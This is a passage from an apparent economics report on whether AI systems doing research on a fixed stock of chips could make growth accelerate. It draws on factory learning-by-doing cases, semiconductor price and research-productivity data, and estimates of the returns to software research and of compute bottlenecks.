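Factories provide cleaner examples of fixed equipment. The most famous is an ironworks at Horndal in Sweden. In 1961 the economist Erik Lundberg reported that its output per hour of work had risen by about 2% a year from 1935 to 1950, or about 35% in total, with no significant new investment. Kenneth Arrow used the case in 1962 to support a theory of learning by doing, in which workers become more productive by producing. Economists still call such gains the Horndal effect.

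Paul David found a similar effect at a textile mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, between 1835 and 1856, and also attributed it to learning.

Later researchers doubted that learning explained all of the productivity growth at Horndal and Lowell. Hendel and Spiegel (2014) summarise their findings in *Small Steps for Workers, a Giant Leap for Productivity*. At Horndal, Mats Genberg found small alterations to the equipment, changes in organisation and harder work. For Lowell, William Lazonick and Thomas Brush pointed to better relations between managers and workers, while James Bessen concluded that the mill had switched to more experienced workers. Harder work and more experienced workers both increase the labour input, even if hours stay the same. Economists had also long attributed the rapid productivity gains in Second World War shipbuilding to learning, until Peter Thompson showed that a large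 part came from unmeasured capital improvements.

### A steel mill that doubled its output

Hendel and Spiegel had much better data, from a mill that melted scrap in an electric furnace and cast it into billets (plain steel bars). The mill ran day and night with the same furnace, a single product and almost no staff turnover. Average output rose 91%, from 321 tons a day in 1997 to 613 in 2008.

The gain had three parts:

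- The plant ran for 96% of all hours instead of 78%, mainly because maintenance and breakdowns stopped it less often.
- Workers completed 23.7 melts in a full day of operation instead of 17.3.
- Each melt yielded 26.9 tons of billets instead of 23.6.

Multiplied together, these improvements of 22.5%, 37% and 13.9% give the 91%.

The equipment did change somewhat. The owner spent about $25 million on the plant over the period, including two new transformers. It also introduced bonuses for faster production, and in 2004 it added 18 workers to a staff of 85. Hendel and Spiegel looked for jumps in output after each of these events. They attributed 15% of the gain to investment and 18% to changes in the bonuses, and found no clear effect of the extra workers on total output. They could not identify a cause for the remaining two thirds.

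This method probably understates the role of investment. If workers need months of adjustment to get the most from a new transformer, much of its benefit arrives gradually and appears as unexplained growth. Hendel and Spiegel suspect that making full use of the new equipment required small adjustments.

The mill's managers credited trial and error. A longer electric arc, for example, melts scrap faster but wears out the furnace lining, and replacing the lining stops production. Finding the best compromise among many such settings took years. Repetition alone does not seem to have been enough, since the mill's total past output did not help explain productivity once Hendel and Spiegel allowed for a steady trend.

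Daily output rose by about 2.7 tons every month until mid-2001 and by about 1.8 tons every month after that, so annual growth fell from about 10% at the start to 3.5% at the end. The plant was also already running 96% of the time, so running more could add only another 4%.

Hendel and Spiegel also cite similar gains elsewhere. An Indian rail mill raised output per shift by 28% between 2000 and 2003, and Heathrow airport's runway capacity grew by 14% during the 1990s without new runways. But researchers tend to write about plants that improved, so these cases do not show the average rate of improvement for factories that keep their equipment.

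### Why the factories did not accelerate

In Kremer's account, better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas. At the steel mill, by contrast, producing more steel did not add engineers. The people looking for improvements came from outside the production process, and their number barely changed.

Learning by doing contains a weak version of the feedback, because a more efficient plant gains experience faster. Suppose a plant's efficiency is proportional to its total past output raised to the power b. On fixed equipment, this is equivalent to the research equation with λ = 1 and r = b. Growth accelerates only if b is above 1, which means that doubling total past output more than doubles efficiency.

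Learning from experience would accelerate growth only if the efficiency gains were enormous. If each doubling of experience raised efficiency by 25%, the learning exponent b would be 0.32. The plant would need 8.6 times as much cumulative output to double its efficiency, and each doubling of efficiency would take 4.3 times as long as the last. Even if learning explained all the productivity growth at Horndal and Lowell, it would not be a reason to expect acceleration.

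### From farms and furnaces to computers

A data centre where people write the software resembles the steel mill. Its owner can expect years of improvement from machines already installed, and their rated capacity is a poor guide to what they can eventually do. But software gains can be larger than the factory gains, because a better algorithm can remove most of the operations a computation needs, while a furnace must still melt every ton of scrap. The NanoGPT programmers made training nineteen times faster on the same chips, whereas the mill took more than a decade to double its output.

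When AI systems do the research, the data centre becomes more like Kremer's farming economy, with chips in place of land and running programs in place of people. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, much as better farming let the same land support more inventors.

But the feedback in the data centre is weaker. With λ and β both included, Kremer's model makes the growth rate of technology proportional to

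A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

where 1 − α is the weight of land. Growth accelerates when r = λ/β is greater than that weight. If land's weight is one third, r has to exceed only 0.33. If it is 0.1, the figure in Roodman's simulations and in a version of Kremer's model with capital, r has to exceed only 0.1. In a data centre with fixed chips, a 1% gain in efficiency supports only 1% more researchers, so r has to exceed 1.

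A smooth acceleration of population over thousands of years would not show that r is above 1. Kremer suggested values that imply an r of 2, but only by assuming that technology improves by 2% a year when population grows by 1%, as if the whole population did research. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a published estimate of about 0.32 for the US economy. That would have been enough for acceleration with land's weight at 0.1, but it is far too low for acceleration with a fixed stock of chips.

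Erdil and Besiroglu still expect that AI could restore the old feedback, because companies can use their profits to add AI workers in a way they cannot add people. That argument relies on building more computers, so it does not apply when the stock of computers is fixed.

The comparison with land is also limited because every additional person in Kremer's model brought another brain. The physical equipment that did the thinking therefore grew about 750-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1960, while the land stayed fixed. In a data centre with a fixed number of chips, the thinking equipment stays constant, and neither the farms nor the factories are an example of that.

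## Semiconductor data: prices, performance and the inputs behind them

The history of computer chips is the best evidence on how much growth better machines can drive, but chipmakers also kept adding researchers and factories, and their customers kept adding computers. We have to separate the contribution of efficiency from that of these growing inputs.

### Why measures of chip progress disagree

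Moore's law concerns transistor density, the number of transistors per unit of chip area. If density doubles every two years, it grows by 41% a year. Density is easy to measure, but a chip's owner cares more about how much work the chip does, what it costs and how much power it draws.

Until about 2004, engineers could double the number of transistors on a given area without raising its power use, a regularity called Dennard scaling. When it ended, heat stopped them from making chips run ever more steps per second. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) attribute part of the later improvement to putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores help with jobs that split into parts, but they do little for a single sequence of steps. On the industry's standard tests of whole-number arithmetic, the cost of doing many tasks at once fell by 22%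 a year between 2005 and 2015, while the cost of finishing one task quickly fell by only 13% a year. The slower rate matters for research that has to happen in sequence, and the need to do some research in sequence is one of Trammell's reasons for expecting a limit on parallel work.

Measured growth in performance per dollar also depends on the choice of test. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared two sets of tests on the same 30 personal computers, released over 11 months. Performance per dollar rose at an annual rate of 27% on one set and 46% on the other, and the publishers could not explain the difference. Neither set weighted its tasks by their economic importance.

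For AI chips, the answer also depends on what an owner holds fixed. The table uses prices, power ratings and speeds that the research group Epoch AI collected for four Nvidia chips. Speed means peak 8-bit operations per second, the standard that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes.

| Chip | Approximate price | Maximum power | Speed per chip (A100 = 1) | Speed per dollar | Speed per watt |
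|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $12,000 | 400 W | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| H100 | $25,000 | 700 W | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| B200 | $37,000 | 1,200 W | 8.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| B300 | $43,000 | 1,400 W | 8.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

Switching from A100s to B200s gives an owner eight times the computing power if the number of chips stays the same, but only about 2.6 or 2.7 times as much if the budget or power supply is fixed.

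By this standard the B300 looks worse than the B200, since it costs more and draws more power for the same speed. But Epoch AI also uses a measure that multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each, which can reflect faster work in other number formats. On that measure, the B300 offers about a third more performance per dollar than the B200.

All these figures are theoretical peaks. Actual speed depends on software, memory and the connections between chips. Performance-per-dollar figures also usually leave out running costs. For instance, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts the purchase price but not electricity or cooling.

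### The falling cost of a computation

Nordhaus built the longest record of computing costs. He measures computing power in units roughly equal to the power of a person who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. By 2006, computers had improved on manual calculation by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the standard used.

Progress was slow until about 1944, when the trend changed abruptly. The table gives Nordhaus's estimates of how fast costs fell after that, along with later estimates from Coyle and Hampton and from Epoch AI. The original studies report growth in different kinds of logarithm, so the table converts everything to ordinary, inflation-adjusted annual percentages.

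| Period | What the estimate covers | Annual fall in cost | Years for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | Computers | 36% | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | Computers | 35% | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | Computers | 30% | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | Computers | 19% | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | Computers | 52% | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | Computers | 46% | 1.1 |
| 2000–2005 | General-purpose processors | 36% | 1.5 |
| 2005–2015 | General-purpose processors | 19% | 3.4 |
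| 2015–2022 | General-purpose processors | 3% | 21 |
| 2006–2015 | Graphics chips | 28% | 2.1 |
| 2015–2022 | Graphics chips | 17% | 3.7 |
| 2023–2025 | AI chips | 33% | 1.7 |

The rows do not form one continuous series, because the price of a whole computer and the price of its processor can move differently. Even so, they don't fit Kurzweil's claim that the doubling time keeps getting shorter. Costs began falling quickly in the 1940s, were falling more slowly by the late 1970s, and began falling faster again in the mid-1980s. Nordhaus could not determine the cause of the slowdown. The shortest halving time in the table is for 1985–1995.

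Nordhaus found that from 1982 to 2001, performance grew about 18 percentage points a year faster than Moore's law for transistor density would predict. But Coyle and Hampton found that the performance of general-purpose processors has grown more slowly than Moore's law in every period since 2000.

### Did chip prices stop falling quickly after 2000?

The US producer price index, an official measure of the prices producers receive, suggests that chip prices have barely fallen since the early 2000s. Economists disagree about how much of this slowdown in price declines is real.

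The official index tracks the price of each chip model over time, an approach economists call the matched-model method. Suppose a chip sells for $300, and then its maker releases one twice as fast for the same price. If the maker cuts the old chip to $150, the index falls by half and correctly reflects the improvement. If the maker keeps the old chip at $300 until it goes off the market, the index does not move, although buyers now get twice the speed for the same money.

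In *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) found that Intel, the dominant maker of computer processors, became much less likely during the 2000s to change a chip's list price over its life. They therefore built a hedonic index, which estimates how much buyers pay for a chip's characteristics and adjusts prices for improvements in them. Their index matched the official one until 2004, but from 2008 to 2013 it fell by 43% a year while the official one fell by 8%.

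*Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2021) reports that the cost of making a transistor fell by an average of 20% to 30% a year "while it lasted", which implies that this pace has ended. In a 2017 presentation, Flamm said that price measurement had improved in the late 1990s and early 2000s but then got worse, partly because private data had deteriorated.

Coyle and Hampton's figures partly support both sides. Between 2005 and 2015, the cost of computing on general-purpose processors fell much faster than the official index, as Byrne and colleagues had argued. But it fell only about half as fast as between 2000 and 2005, and after 2015 it fell no faster than the official index. Their tests mainly cover high-end servers, so the results may not apply to every kind of computer.

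Much of the remaining progress moved to graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for video and now widely used for AI. Coyle and Hampton calculated a combined cost for both kinds of chip. From 2015 to 2022, this cost fell 4% a year if GPUs did 5% of computing by the end, and 17% a year if they did half. So it is hard to say whether computing costs kept falling quickly without knowing which chips people used.

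Chip prices can also fall because profit margins shrink. In *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, Aizcorbe (2002) found that part of the fall in processor prices came from a substantial drop in Intel's markups. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel later warned against using chip prices or costs to judge the pace of technology, even over fairly long periods. A data centre with a fixed budget can buy more computing whether chips fall in price or improve in design, but price cuts that come out of profit margins have to stop when the margins run out.

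### The recent record of AI chips

Between 2023 and 2025, the inflation-adjusted performance per dollar of AI chips rose by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI calculated this from sales of 24 kinds of chip, giving more weight to those that buyers spent more on.

Growth was uneven over the three years this average covers. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. This jump came from the timing of a new product, so it doesn't show that progress was accelerating.

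A longer comparison shows no acceleration. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation as the P100 did in 2016, but it is roughly 200 times as fast. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times as high, which is also growth of about 49% a year. Two chips are too few to establish a trend, but the match suggests that the recent pace is not unusual.

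Profit margins affect these figures too. In Epoch AI's data, the TPU v6e, which Google designed for its own use, delivers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the GB300. Google's cost for the TPU includes only the manufacturing partners' margin, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's much larger one. An outside buyer would probably pay more for the TPU than Google does.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still gives growth of 49% a year, but the underlying sales data end in December 2025. The data also use one fixed price for most chips, so they would not reflect later price changes. Scarce memory could cause such a change. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes memory modules as expensive components tightly integrated into AI chips. If memory prices rise, performance per dollar can fall even if the chips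 are just as fast.

### How much growth came from better chips

The computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Buyers got more computing power partly because each dollar bought more and partly because they spent more dollars. These two effects multiply, so logarithms are the natural way to divide the credit:

ln(1.49) / ln(3.3) = 0.40 / 1.19 = 0.33

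Better performance per dollar therefore explains about a third of the growth. The other two thirds came from spending, which must have risen about 2.2-fold a year.

We can check this against Epoch AI's quarterly spending figures, which add up to about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, all in 2025 dollars.

| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
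| Spending | × 3.1 | × 1.6 | × 5.0 |
| Performance per dollar | × 1.2 | × 1.9 | × 2.3 |
| Computing power bought | × 3.8 | × 3.1 | × 11.8 |
| Share of growth from performance per dollar | 15% | 57% | 35% |

The overall share is again about a third, but it averages two very different years. In 2024, nearly all the growth came from buying more chips of much the same quality. In 2025, better chips contributed more than higher spending.

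The result changes if power is the fixed input. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold each year. Computing power per watt therefore rose by about a third each year. By the same logarithmic method, this improvement accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in computing power, and additional power accounts for the rest.

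Growth in total computing power sped up for a time. According to Epoch AI, the amount added each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. Performance per dollar was nearly flat in 2023, so the surge came from buyers spending more after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and a fixed stock of chips would have gained almost nothing from it.

### Factories and yields

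The gains per dollar also depended on capital outside the data centre. Slides in a 2004 roadmap report from JEITA, Japan's electronics industry association, set out the basic relationship:

cost per transistor = cost of processing an area of silicon / number of transistors on that area

Each new generation of manufacturing technology shrinks the smallest features by about 30%, so a transistor takes up half the area. If processing cost nothing extra, the cost per transistor would also halve.

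Processing a given area of silicon often became more expensive. If density doubled every two years and the processing cost per area stayed the same, the cost per transistor would fall by 29% a year. Flamm puts the actual fall at 20% to 30% a year. At the lower end, the processing cost per area must have risen by about 13% a year, doubling in less than six years and offsetting part of the saving from smaller transistors.

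A factory for the most advanced chips now costs tens of billions of dollars, according to Carpinelli and colleagues. Engineers also need specialised knowledge to adjust the process until the yield, the share of chips that work, is high enough to be economical.

Learning to raise yields is the part of chipmaking that most resembles the steel mill. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 chips a week and half of them work. If engineers raise the yield to 90%, output of working chips rises 80%, from 5,000 to 9,000 a week, with the same equipment. But the yield cannot exceed 100%, so further improvements can add only another 11%. Over the long run, most of the fall in the cost per transistor had to come from new generations of technology, which required new equipment.

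Factories also take time to build, as do the data centres that use their chips. Epoch AI estimates that building a one-gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as a million US homes, takes around two years.

### What eighteen times the research effort achieved

Moore's law held for decades because the industry kept increasing its research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

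To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from 1971 to 2014. They divided the total by the average income of college-educated men to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. This number grew by about 6.8% a year. They assumed that transistor density grew at a steady 35% a year, continuously compounded, or doubled every two years.

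In steady growth, the research equation makes density grow r times as fast as research effort, so these two numbers are enough to calculate r:

r = 35 / 6.8 ≈ 5.1

Each time research effort doubled, density doubled about five times. The result does not depend on λ, because with a lower λ the same data imply a proportionally lower β.

Bloom and colleagues counted the research spending in several ways. A narrow count, which included only research likely to be about semiconductors, showed an 8-fold rise in effort, giving an r of 7.3. A broad count showed a 26-fold rise, giving an r of 4.6. Intel's own research effort rose 347-fold, which would imply an r of 2.6, but Intel was a tiny company in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research. All the estimates are well above 1.

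#### Why growth did not accelerate

An r of 5 is far above the threshold for acceleration, yet chip density grew at a steady rate for more than 40 years. The threshold applies only when better chips supply more research labour, and in this period companies had to hire engineers to get more of it. Chips became about 3 million times as dense over those years, while research effort rose only 18-fold.

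With λ = 1, the chip data imply a β of about 0.19. If the number of researchers is fixed, a 1% rise in density raises the rate of improvement by only 0.81%, so growth slows. If the chips did the research, the same 1% rise would also supply 1% more researchers. Adding the two effects, as Cunningham and colleagues do with feedback loops, would give a total of 1.81%, and growth would accelerate.

It would accelerate absurdly fast. With growth starting at 35% a year, the formula for the date of the singularity gives

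t* = 1 / [(1 − 0.19) × 0.35] ≈ 3.5 years

If chips had been able to do all the research in 1971, and nothing else had mattered, the model implies that density would have become infinite by about 1975. With λ = 0.5, it would have taken about seven years. Chips in 1971 could do almost none of the research. Even if they could have done all of it, nobody could have developed and built dozens of generations of chip factories in that time.

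#### Is it really getting harder?

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objected to the basic premise of an earlier version of the research, questioning why economists treat exponential growth as the natural standard. It argued that going from 32 million to 64 million times the density of 1970 is a much larger step than the first doubling, so needing about 25 times as many researchers should not be surprising.

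Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors that each unit of research effort added to a given area in a year rose about 165,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues still call research harder, because each unit of effort produced a smaller percentage gain in density. Both descriptions fit the same data and lead to the same r. The percentage gain is the relevant measure for fixed capital, because the number of AI researchers a data centre can run grows in proportion to its efficiency.

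### Why the figure of 5 may mislead

The calculation attributes all of the increase in density to research. It includes research spending by equipment makers but excludes the cost of building and equipping factories, although new generations of chips could not exist without those factories.

A simple extension of the research equation shows how much this might matter. Let F be factory capital and suppose that the growth rate of density is

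δ L^λ F^φ A^(−β)

where φ measures how much factory capital contributes to progress. Growth is steady when the growing inputs exactly offset the rising difficulty, so β equals λ times the growth of research plus φ times the growth of factory capital, all divided by the growth of density. Suppose λ and φ are both 0.5, and factory capital grows by 15% a year. These values are only illustrative. They give β = 0.31, so λ/β is 1.6. If factory capital then stopped growing while AI systems did the research, growth could still accelerate, but far more slowly than an r of 5 would suggest.

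Even this is optimistic, because the equation allows more research to make up for missing factories. If research and factories are poor substitutes, the condition r × θ > 1 applies, where θ now measures how much existing factories improve as chips improve. With r at 5.1, θ would have to be above 0.2, so a 10% improvement in chips would have to let the same factories improve by at least 2%, indefinitely. Engineers can often achieve that for a while by raising yields, but not once nearly every chip works.

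Bloom and colleagues also point out that discoveries in other fields, such as materials science, may help chipmakers. Their measure leaves out the research behind those discoveries. Outside help would have made research productivity appear to rise, so the omission does not weaken their conclusion that it fell. But it does mean that the industry's own research achieved less than the measure credits it with, so r is too high.

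Computers may cause a similar error. Chip designers use them heavily, and a dollar spent on computers in 2014 bought far more computing power than in 1971. Dividing research spending by researchers' pay treats that dollar as a fixed fraction of a researcher. If better computers made engineers more productive, true research effort grew faster than 6.8% a year. Bringing r down to 1 would require growth of 35% a year, or a rise of about 3 million-fold instead of 18-fold. An increase that large is hard to believe, but one large enough to halve r is believable.

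Density may also be the wrong measure of output, because data centres are used for computation, and the cost of computation has followed a different path. If research effort kept growing by 6.8% a year after 2014, progress from 2015 to 2022 implies an r of about 0.5 for general-purpose processors and 2.8 for graphics chips. Both estimates are weak evidence, since companies moved research from one kind of chip to the other during those years. They do show that the r of 5 from the Moore's law era may not hold for the chips that matter now.

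The research effort behind the known growth in recent AI chips' performance per dollar has not been measured. If that effort grew by more than 49% a year, as it may have during a spending boom, this rapid progress would still be consistent with an r below 1.

The calculation also ignores the time it took to design, manufacture and install each improvement before anyone could use it. A minimum delay of this kind rules out a singularity even when r is well above 1.

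### Where the fixed-capital model fits

The research side of the model fits the history of chips fairly well. Growing research effort produced steady exponential progress, as the equation predicts when β is positive. The returns were also high enough that automated research could plausibly speed up chip design.

The assumption of a fixed capital stock does not fit the data on AI chip spending. Between 2023 and 2025, buyers spent about $355 billion on AI chips, according to Epoch AI's figures. If chips last five years, replacing them at constant cost would take about $71 billion a year. By the end of 2025, buyers were spending at an annual rate of $240 billion.

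Suppose buyers had cut their spending to the replacement level at that point, while performance per dollar kept rising 49% a year. The stock would have done only 14% more work after one year and 1.9 times as much after three, because most of the chips in use would still have been old. If total computing power had instead kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would have risen 36-fold in three years.

Even the 1.9-fold gain assumes that chip factories keep advancing as quickly as they did when their customers were spending more every year. With less revenue, chipmakers would probably do less research and build fewer factories. If they stopped investing in new equipment altogether, AI systems could still design better chips for the existing factories and help raise yields. But new designs could no longer rely on the regular shrinking of transistors that made Moore's law possible.

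## Statistical estimates: what research has gained from given hardware

Software is the purest case of rising efficiency on fixed hardware, because better programs can run on chips already installed. Economists estimate the returns to software research, r, by comparing the past growth rates of software efficiency and research effort. Both rates are uncertain, and estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, the threshold above which progress accelerates.

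### How researchers measure better software

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho describes two ways to estimate, from existing models, how fast the training computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen. The simpler one is to pick a test score, find the models that reached it, and measure how quickly their training computation fell over time. Usually only a few models qualify, so the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

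The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems and credit software with any improvement that more computing power does not explain. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 for language models released between 2012 and 2023, and found that efficiency grew about 3-fold a year. They assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time. A later critic argued that, without this assumption, efficiency growth might be up to nine times slower.

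Gundlach and colleagues (2025) instead retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the gains to larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as 1.5-fold a year for small runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. These figures cover only pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Ho's best guess for all training software, including the later stages that teach models to reason, is 10-fold a year.

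The table adds two estimates that Tadepalli uses, one for image recognition and one for the cost of running language models. The ranges are the published intervals, with confidence levels from 80% to 95%.

| What improved | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Pretraining, small runs | 1.5-fold | Not given |
| Pretraining, largest runs | 2.5-fold | Not given |
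| Training for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Running language models | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| All training software (Ho's guess) | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Cunningham and colleagues also write that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They cite no source, and the figure looks high next to Karpathy's comparison, in which the new run used 220 times fewer chip-hours, partly because its chips were faster. On Karpathy's numbers, software improved by less than 2.2-fold a year. The two comparisons need not match exactly, because Karpathy's target was a score on a set of tests rather than accuracy at predicting text.

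Most of these estimates concern training, but the number of AI researchers a data centre can host depends on inference, the computation needed to run a trained model. The 3.2-fold figure comes from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better hardware. Raw prices for a fixed ability fell much faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Companies achieved part of this drop by using more computing power in training to make models cheaper to run, which a data centre with fixed chips could do only to a limited extent.

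### Gains that depend on larger training runs

Past progress may overstate what fixed hardware can deliver, because some innovations help large training runs more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. As companies moved to larger runs, the measured gain from this one innovation kept rising without any further research.

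Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 across all the innovations they studied. According to Tadepalli, only about 2.6-fold of this gain was independent of scale. Most of the gain came from the switch to the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. This evidence is only suggestive, because the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations and the conclusions concern runs 100,000 times larger.

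Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show why scale matters. Let T be the computing power used for training and A the quality of the algorithms, and suppose

ability = T × the smaller of A and T

Better algorithms raise ability only while A is below T. If T is fixed, ability can never exceed T², however good the algorithms become.

They also give a reason to expect better. Companies may have looked for algorithms suited to large runs because their computing power was growing. Researchers with a fixed number of chips would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. But that search could be difficult. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also need the most computing power to find and test.

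Better training data also complicates the measurements. The small language model DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of the larger BERT with 3% of the training computation, because it learned from BERT's output. Epoch AI notes that efficiency estimates typically count only the small model's computation. The saving is real for anyone who already has the larger model, but training the larger model also took computation.

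### Estimates of r

As with computer chips, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, provided both have been growing steadily. If efficiency triples every year while research input doubles,

r = ln(3) / ln(2) ≈ 1.6

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies more elaborate statistics to Stockfish, a free chess program that its developers have updated frequently since 2013. Chess provides unusually good data because researchers can measure how much less computing time each new version needs to play as well as an old one. Stockfish's efficiency mostly rose in small steps, but it jumped in 2020 when the developers added neural networks. The paper estimates r at 0.83.

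Tadepalli compares it with estimates by Ho and Whitfill (2025), by Davidson and Houlden (2025), and by Eth and Davidson in the Forethought paper on software intelligence explosions.

| Field | Source | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
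| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Several fields | Eth and Davidson | Not given | 1 to 4 |

At face value, the estimates in the table slightly favour acceleration. Chess has the best data but least resembles today's AI research, and the whole range of the estimate for language models is above 1.

These ranges leave out much of the uncertainty, because researchers first have to decide what counts as research input. Erdil and colleagues point out that for chess one could count only the people working on the leading programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, and faster growth in input gives a lower estimate of r.

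The next table shows how much this choice matters for AI. It divides four of the efficiency rates above by three measures of research input that Tadepalli reports: staff at leading AI companies, that staff combined with the computing power used for experiments, and research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector.

| Efficiency gain per year | Company staff (2.4-fold a year) | Staff and experiments (3.2-fold) | Sector-wide staff (1.23-fold) |
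|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.47 | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.07 | 0.80 | 4.4 |
| 3-fold | 1.28 | 0.96 | 5.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.68 | 2.00 | 11 |

Estimates of r range from 0.35 to 11. Counting only a leading company's own staff leaves out some of the research behind its models, because leading companies also use ideas from universities and from one another. But a count of staff across the whole sector includes many people whose work never affects the best models.

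Better statistics cannot fully solve this problem. Erdil and colleagues suggest that any measure of research input should, at a minimum, predict progress better than a model in which research has no effect. They report that often no available measure does.

### Researchers or their computers?

The most serious flaw in these estimates is that computing power grew alongside the number of researchers. Suppose a company doubles its research staff and triples the computing power they use for experiments, and software then improves faster. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth attributes to the researchers all the gains that the additional experiments made possible. Those experiments would not happen in a data centre with fixed chips.

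Adding experimental computing power to the research input, as in the middle column of the table, corrects only part of the error. It gives a fairer estimate of what researchers and experiments achieve together, but on fixed chips only the supply of researchers can keep growing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for acceleration in that case. It depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental computing power:

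- If σ is above 1, labour can replace experiments, and growth accelerates when r exceeds 1.
- If σ equals 1, growth accelerates when r multiplied by labour's weight in research exceeds 1.
- If σ is below 1, growth cannot keep accelerating unless new ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

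In the estimate that Tadepalli cites, experiments account for about two thirds of research spending, so labour has a weight of one third. If σ equals 1, r would then have to exceed 3 to sustain superexponential growth. Every central estimate in the table of published values would fall below that threshold. The language-model estimate of 1.89, multiplied by labour's weight, would be only 0.63, when it would need to exceed 1.

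### Can researchers replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, computing and researchers are probably good substitutes.

By this method, σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), meaning that a 1% rise in pay relative to the price of computing went with a 2.58% rise in computing power per employee. On that estimate, a fixed supply of chips would not stop research from accelerating.

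But researchers may need to test ideas on models almost as large as the latest ones, and those models kept growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated another version, in which the input is the number of nearly full-size experiments a company can afford. Although computing got cheaper, training runs grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay. In this version, σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that no amount of additional thinking can replace a missing experiment.

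The data cannot show which version is right. There are 27 yearly observations, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for each company's experiments, so they assumed that research always used a third as much computing power as training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that their estimate for that version could be badly wrong.

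A later estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests a very different balance, with about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A different but constant ratio would not change the estimates of σ, but if the ratio shifted over time, both estimates could be wrong.

The version with full-size experiments has some statistical support. Taking the size of training runs into account completely changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right input. However, the version with raw computing power relies on somewhat better data.

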